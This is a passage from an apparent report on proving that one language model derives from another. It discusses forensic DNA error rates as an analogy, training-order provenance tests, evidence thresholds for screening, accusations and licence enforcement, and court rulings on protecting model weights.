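The Netherlands Forensic Institute, which has published its own error counts, recorded 2,190 quality problems in about 472,000 DNA tests from 2008 to 2012, or roughly 1 in 216 (Butler, 2015, *DNA Error Rates*). Most of these were not false matches. *Error Rates in Forensic DNA Analysis* (Kloosterman, Sjerps and Quak, 2014) reports that the institute caught most known contamination before issuing a report, but that a few critical errors were discovered only afterwards. Contamination of crime samples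 was the most serious problem because it often could not be reversed. Using the wrong file in a lineage test has a similar effect, because the mistake carries over to every later analysis of that file.

Butler also reviewed a dataset of 11,200 genotypes that he had largely compiled himself and found seven errors. Two arose because the software imported only two values when a sample had three. Careful experts can therefore make mistakes in routine data handling at a rate of about 1 in 1,600, which is far higher than the p-values of good lineage tests.

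An average error rate does not settle a particular case. The US National Research Council argued in 1996 that the question is whether the laboratory made a critical error in the case at hand. Kloosterman and colleagues recommend estimating the probability of an undetected error for the specific case and reporting it separately from the match probability when a court asks or there are signs of error. A lineage tester could similarly report the p-value alongside a list of the checks on files, code and controls. Nobody seems to have measured how often lineage testers make such errors, so any value for *e* is currently a judgement.

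### Training order as separate evidence

Evidence from a different source can raise the limit set by *e*. The training-order tests in Kuditipudi and colleagues' *Blackbox Model Provenance* work because language models tend to memorise later examples better than earlier ones. If A's developer shuffled the examples at random, how well an independent model recalls them should be unrelated to their order in A's training.

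To run the test, A's developer computes the probability B assigns to each example, then the rank correlation between these probabilities and the training order. Subtracting an independent reference model's log-probabilities removes much of the noise, since some texts are easier to predict than others. The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the test uses many examples. With a million, a correlation of 0.01 gives a *t* value of about 10 and a p-value below 10⁻²².

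Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after 2.3 trillion further tokens of training, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

The test can also help show which model derives from the other. Suppose A is a fine-tuned Llama model, and its developer tests only the order of A's own fine-tuning data. Neither a model from which A derives nor a sibling that branched off from Llama earlier was exposed to that order, so a positive result points to something passing from A to B.

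A positive result on a training-order test may not mean that the second model inherited model A's weights. The same researchers detected traces of training order in generated text, so a model distilled from A's outputs might also test positive. A positive weight comparison would show that the models share weights. Together, the two results make a much stronger case for derivation than either alone.

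The training order must be on record before B becomes available. Otherwise, A's developer could sort the examples by the probability B assigns them and claim that this was the training order. Depositing a hash of the order at the time of training would prevent this. Both tests could still fail if the investigator has the wrong copy of B.

### How much evidence each use needs

A site that screens uploaded models can accept many false positives if it follows the screen with a slower, stricter test. With a 1% false-positive rate, only about 100 of every 10,000 unrelated uploads would need the second test. The site should not publish the list of models flagged by the initial screen.

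A private inquiry to the other developer also needs only moderate confidence, because it does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. The developer may have a licence, may have started from the same public model, or may be able to resolve the matter by sharing a checkpoint.

A public accusation can damage a company before anyone checks it, so the accuser should aim for something like 99% confidence. If mistakes cause a false positive once in 1,000 cases, reaching 99% requires that the odds of derivation were already about 1 to 10 before the test. An accuser who found the match by searching thousands of models starts with lower odds, and so needs suitable control pairs, a repeat of the test by a separate team, and evidence of which model derives from the other before publishing. The accuser should also give the other developer a chance to respond. The accusers of Pangu and Solar Open published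 without most of these steps.

In licence enforcement, how much the direction of descent matters depends on who makes the claim. Meta's terms require products that use Llama 3 to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". To enforce this, Meta needs to show only that a model descends from Llama 3, whether directly or through someone else's fine-tuned version. The developer of one such version has a harder task, because a rival model could match it just by sharing Llama 3 as an ancestor. That developer must show that the rival inherited changes the developer made to Llama 3.

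In US civil cases, the claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely than not. Criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which courts do not define as a number. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which suggests odds of at least 10 to 1. If the likelihood ratio is limited to 1,000, starting odds of 1 to 1,000 rise only to even, which fails both standards. Starting odds of 1 to 100 rise to 10 to 1, which meets the civil standard and just reaches the ratio Blackstone's saying suggests.

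US federal courts also examine the method itself. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court wrote that judges ordinarily "should consider the known or potential rate of error" of a scientific technique. As Butler notes, the other factors are whether the method is testable, peer-reviewed, governed by standards and generally accepted. An expert using the single matching test can cite a proven false-positive rate, provided that one developer's training records support the test's assumptions. For AWM or the double matching test, the expert can cite only benchmarks. Even on a generous count, these support upper bounds on the false-positive rate no lower than 2% to 3%. None of these figures includes mistakes in handling files.

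A Chinese court has ruled on the use of another company's model parameters. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, had built a model that turns photographs into comic-style images, and it sued Yiruike over a model in Yiruike's B612 app. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court upheld a judgment against Yiruike. It protected Douyin's model under unfair-competition law but not copyright law. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) quotes the court's finding that a model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests protected under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law".

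Mondaq's *The Evolving China's Judicial Practice in Anti-Unfair Competition* reports that the defendant used the model's structure and parameters directly. This is the easiest kind of derivation to detect by comparing weights, since unchanged parameters would be identical. The ruling is a precedent for protecting weights, but it therefore offers little guidance on how much similarity would prove derivation after a trillion tokens of further training.

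When the defendant's weights are private, a claimant may have nothing to compare before a court orders disclosure. Without access to the defendant's weights, training data and development history, it may be impossible to tell whether stolen code contributed to a model, according to Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. The law firm Beck Reed Riden describes a similar problem in 2019, when the self-driving car company WeRide could not yet inspect its rival's code. WeRide's expert argued that the rival could not have developed its technology independently, and the court relied on that reasoning. A claimant could argue similarly about a language model, but the evidence would be indirect, and a later comparison of the weights could contradict it.
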